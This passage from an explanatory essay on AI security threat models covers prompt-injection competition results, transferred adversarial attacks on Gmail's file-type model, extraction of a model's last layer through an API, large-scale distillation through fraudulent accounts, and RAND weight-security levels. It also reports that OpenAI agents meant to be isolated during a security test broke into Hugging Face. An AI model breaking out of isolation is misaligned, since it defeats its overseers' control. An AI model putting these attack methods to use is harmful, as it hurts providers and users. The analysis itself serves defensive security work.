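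Dziemian and colleagues warn that their rules favoured the attacker, who could see the whole conversation beforehand and knew which action to aim for. In practice, an attacker would first have to find this out. The researchers therefore regard their figures as an upper limit for single-message attacks, not an estimate of how often real ones succeed. They did not study attackers who adapt over several turns.

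The models in the competition are now more than a year old. According to Cross, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones in its tests. If both figures measure the same kind of failure, the model failed almost 300 times as often when the instructions came from outside content. These figures are not comparable with the competition's results, because the tests and attackers differed. OpenAI says in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models had already reached the top of commonly used robustness tests, so it trained another model to look for new attacks.

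By 2026, major developers no longer exclude indirect injection from their threat models. They test for it and publish failure rates. The risk to a user at a low failure rate depends on what the assistant can do. A successful injection can cause an assistant that only summarises web pages to mislead its user, but it lets an attacker do much more if the assistant can also send email and spend money.

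### Attacking a model through a substitute

Companies that sell access to a model usually keep its weights secret, which should prevent some of the strongest attacks. An attacker who has the weights can compute gradients, which show how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use them to quickly find an input that the model gets wrong.

However, models often share weaknesses, so an attacker can do the calculation on a model they have and then try the result on the secret one. Researchers call this a transferred attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tested it on Gmail, which uses a small model to identify each attachment's type before choosing a malware scanner. Google had published a version of that model. By changing 13 bytes of a malicious file, the researchers fooled the model in 90% of cases, which let them get malware past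 the scanner. Google has since adopted a more resistant model.

The evidence from language models is more mixed. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several families of models. Participants could adapt an attack from one model to the next, so these results may overstate how easily unmodified attacks transfer. The researchers also released 95 attacks that had worked on Alibaba's open Qwen model but on none of the closed models. Keeping weights secret therefore seems to make attacks harder but not impossible.

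### Extracting part of a model through its interface

Customers normally use a commercial model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send prompts and receive answers. Carlini, Paleka and others showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that these answers can reveal some of the model's weights.

To choose its next token, a language model computes a score for every token it knows, perhaps 100,000 of them. In the last step, it multiplies a much shorter list of numbers x, which it has computed from the prompt, by a fixed table of weights W:

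scores = W × x.

If x contains d numbers, every list of scores is a combination of the same d columns of W. Suppose a tiny model has a vocabulary of four tokens, and three prompts produce the scores (1, 1, 3, 4), (2, 1, 5, 5) and (1, 2, 4, 7). The third list is three times the first, minus the second. If every further list is also a combination of the first two, x must contain only two numbers. With enough lists, the attacker can also work out W, except for an unknown mixing of its columns.

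APIs did not return all the scores, but some returned the highest few and let customers raise the score of any token. By raising different tokens in turn, the researchers could recover the rest. They extracted the last layer of two older OpenAI models for under $20 and estimated that extracting GPT-3.5 Turbo's would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

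The result showed that an API can reveal exact information about a model's weights, but one layer is a small part of a model. It would not be enough for attacks on deployed weights that require knowledge of all of them, such as DeepHammer.

### Copying what a model can do

A competitor may not need the weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and they can do it with a rival's model if they can collect enough answers.

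According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies had more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, which is useful for training a model to reason. Others had it grade answers, so that another model could learn from the grades. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

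Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. The companies used resellers that spread requests over many accounts and mixed them with requests from unrelated customers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and new accounts replaced any that Anthropic closed.

Anthropic later attributed a larger campaign to operators linked to Alibaba, according to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from a US think tank. The campaign involved at least 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026, or about 26 per account per day, which is no more than a busy programmer might make. Some accounts may have been very active, but the low average helps explain why a provider has to look for patterns across accounts as well as limit each one.

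In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies of distillation campaigns whose targets also included OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies advised US developers to share information about suspicious accounts and to subtly alter the answers those accounts receive. A customer whom the provider wrongly suspects would then receive worse answers without knowing it, a drawback that the agencies' summary does not address.

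These accounts come from companies with a commercial interest and from one of the governments involved. SCSP stresses that nobody has independently verified Anthropic's counts. It adds that Chinese models' progress on benchmarks is not proof of distillation's effect, since Chinese engineers have also made real advances. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, placed the accusations within a long dispute about the line between fraud and normal industry practice. The evidence that somebody collected answers on a large scale is therefore stronger than the evidence about how much this improved any particular model.

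Distillation gives the competitor a model with similar abilities, not a copy of the weights. The difference may matter little to a developer who mainly fears losing a commercial lead or who worries that others will use those abilities without safeguards. The attacker uses the product much as any customer would, just as the CLKscrew attack used a phone's clock controls as designed. An AI company cannot shut off this access the way Intel could turn off its voltage control, because the model's answers are what it sells. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that providers may be able to stop direct campaigns but will struggle to prevent competitors from buying conversations that other people have had with a model.

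### Attackers that security standards leave out

The exact weights are still worth stealing, and developers' security standards state more openly than most threat models which thieves they should stop. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the research organisation RAND, defined five security levels by the attackers that a developer should be able to resist:

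| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

A developer that aims for level 3 thus excludes the most capable states from its threat model. The report also describes 38 ways of stealing weights and estimates which attackers could use each, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

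ARM's classes for TrustZone also sorted attacks by difficulty, but they assumed that attacks on a running circuit required laboratory equipment. RAND's levels allow for attacks becoming cheaper, since an attack that only states could carry out becomes relevant to level 3 once criminals can afford it. But somebody still has to notice the change and update the estimate. For example, cheap interposers can now defeat confidential computing, which RAND recommended in 2024 as one of the ways to protect weights.

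Developers do not publicly state which level they have reached, according to *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. The speaker said that researchers sometimes still keep weights on laptops, though this was becoming less common. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first set of requirements for level 5, the top level, appeared in 2026. It is evidence that people are working towards that level, but it does not show that any developer has reached it.

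Companies can also exclude attackers in their own safety frameworks. In May 2025, Anthropic began applying a security standard called ASL-3 to its most capable model. The standard did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company. Anthropic justified excluding such states on the grounds that further testing should confirm that the model would add little to the harm they could already do. This justification accepted that a state might steal the weights and relied on the consequences being tolerable, rather than on theft being infeasible or someone else's responsibility. The consequences could be worse than expected if the model proves more useful than the tests suggested, or if the thief passes the weights on to others. Anthropic has since revised the policy.

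Insiders are especially hard to handle under a standard based on access, because they already have access. Software can be in the same position. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a security test had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July.

Protecting a model's weights also doesn't protect the knowledge of how to build it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to this knowledge and lists 44 ways of stealing it. Weights are files that a company can keep in one place, but a useful training method may be in source code, in messages and in the heads of many employees. A thief might learn it from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. A developer that protects its weights very well may therefore protect its training methods much less well.

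### The case that researchers give attackers too much

Exclusions based on access are sometimes right, and several researchers argue that AI security has the opposite problem of assuming attackers have too much access. The best-known version is a 2022 paper by Apruzzese and colleagues with "Real attackers don't compute gradients" in its title. The team, from universities and industry, compared academic attacks with incidents that companies had seen. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify a real attacker who had used gradients.

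The argument is particularly convincing for systems that detect intruders on a company's network. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) explains that an outsider cannot see such a system's weights and normally cannot send it test inputs to learn how it responds. The attacker is also limited because the altered traffic still has to work as an attack. Simple changes to the traffic that require no knowledge of the model are more practical than gradient attacks, and defences against gradient attacks are resource-intensive and bring little benefit in this setting.

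Grosse and colleagues reached a more mixed conclusion in *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023). They asked 271 people who work with AI in industry about their systems and compared the answers with the six attacks that researchers study most. Each attack was relevant to some systems in use, but researchers often assumed that the attacker had information that outsiders rarely have.

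The danger may be smaller than even successful attacks on real products suggest. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published cases and found that academics had carried out some of them without malicious purpose. It is unclear who else would want to carry out those attacks, or whether doing so would achieve their aims.

This critique also applies to the hardware research, since nobody has found criminals using Rowhammer. It applies to part of the poisoning evidence too, since Carlini and colleagues found no sign of poisoning in the datasets they checked.

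It is much weaker against indirect prompt injection and distillation. Neither needs gradients or secret weights, and according to Anthropic and the US agencies, companies have already used distillation on a large scale. Both are simple methods that work through ordinary interfaces, the kind that the work of Apruzzese and colleagues suggests real attackers would use. Their finding is a good reason to spend less on defending against elaborate attacks, but it does not show that attackers cannot carry out simple ones.

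An attacker who does not compute gradients may still have access to the model, so whether they compute gradients is more a matter of method than of access. The Gmail study points out that an attacker could make random changes to a file, test each version on the published model and keep the best.

### When everyone assigns the problem to someone else

Many exclusions are made for reasons other than feasibility. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) categorizes the reasons practitioners gave for considering particular threats relevant or irrelevant to their work. One category is "externalization of responsibility". Other practitioners said that another threat was more likely, or that their model would not be in use for long.

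Leaving a problem to someone else can be sensible. For example, a hospital that rents a language model cannot check billions of training documents, and the model's developer cannot decide which emails the hospital's assistant may read. This works only if each side knows what the other expects and can do it. In confidential computing, it fails when the operator is the attacker.

Image datasets are a more ordinary example of how such an arrangement fails. Two of the ten that Carlini and colleagues studied, PubFig and FaceScrub, published fingerprints that would have revealed replaced images. The maintainers offered no download program and left the checking to users, who relied on scripts that other people had written. Of the six most popular scripts for each dataset, only one checked the fingerprints, and in PubFig's case the user had to run the check separately.
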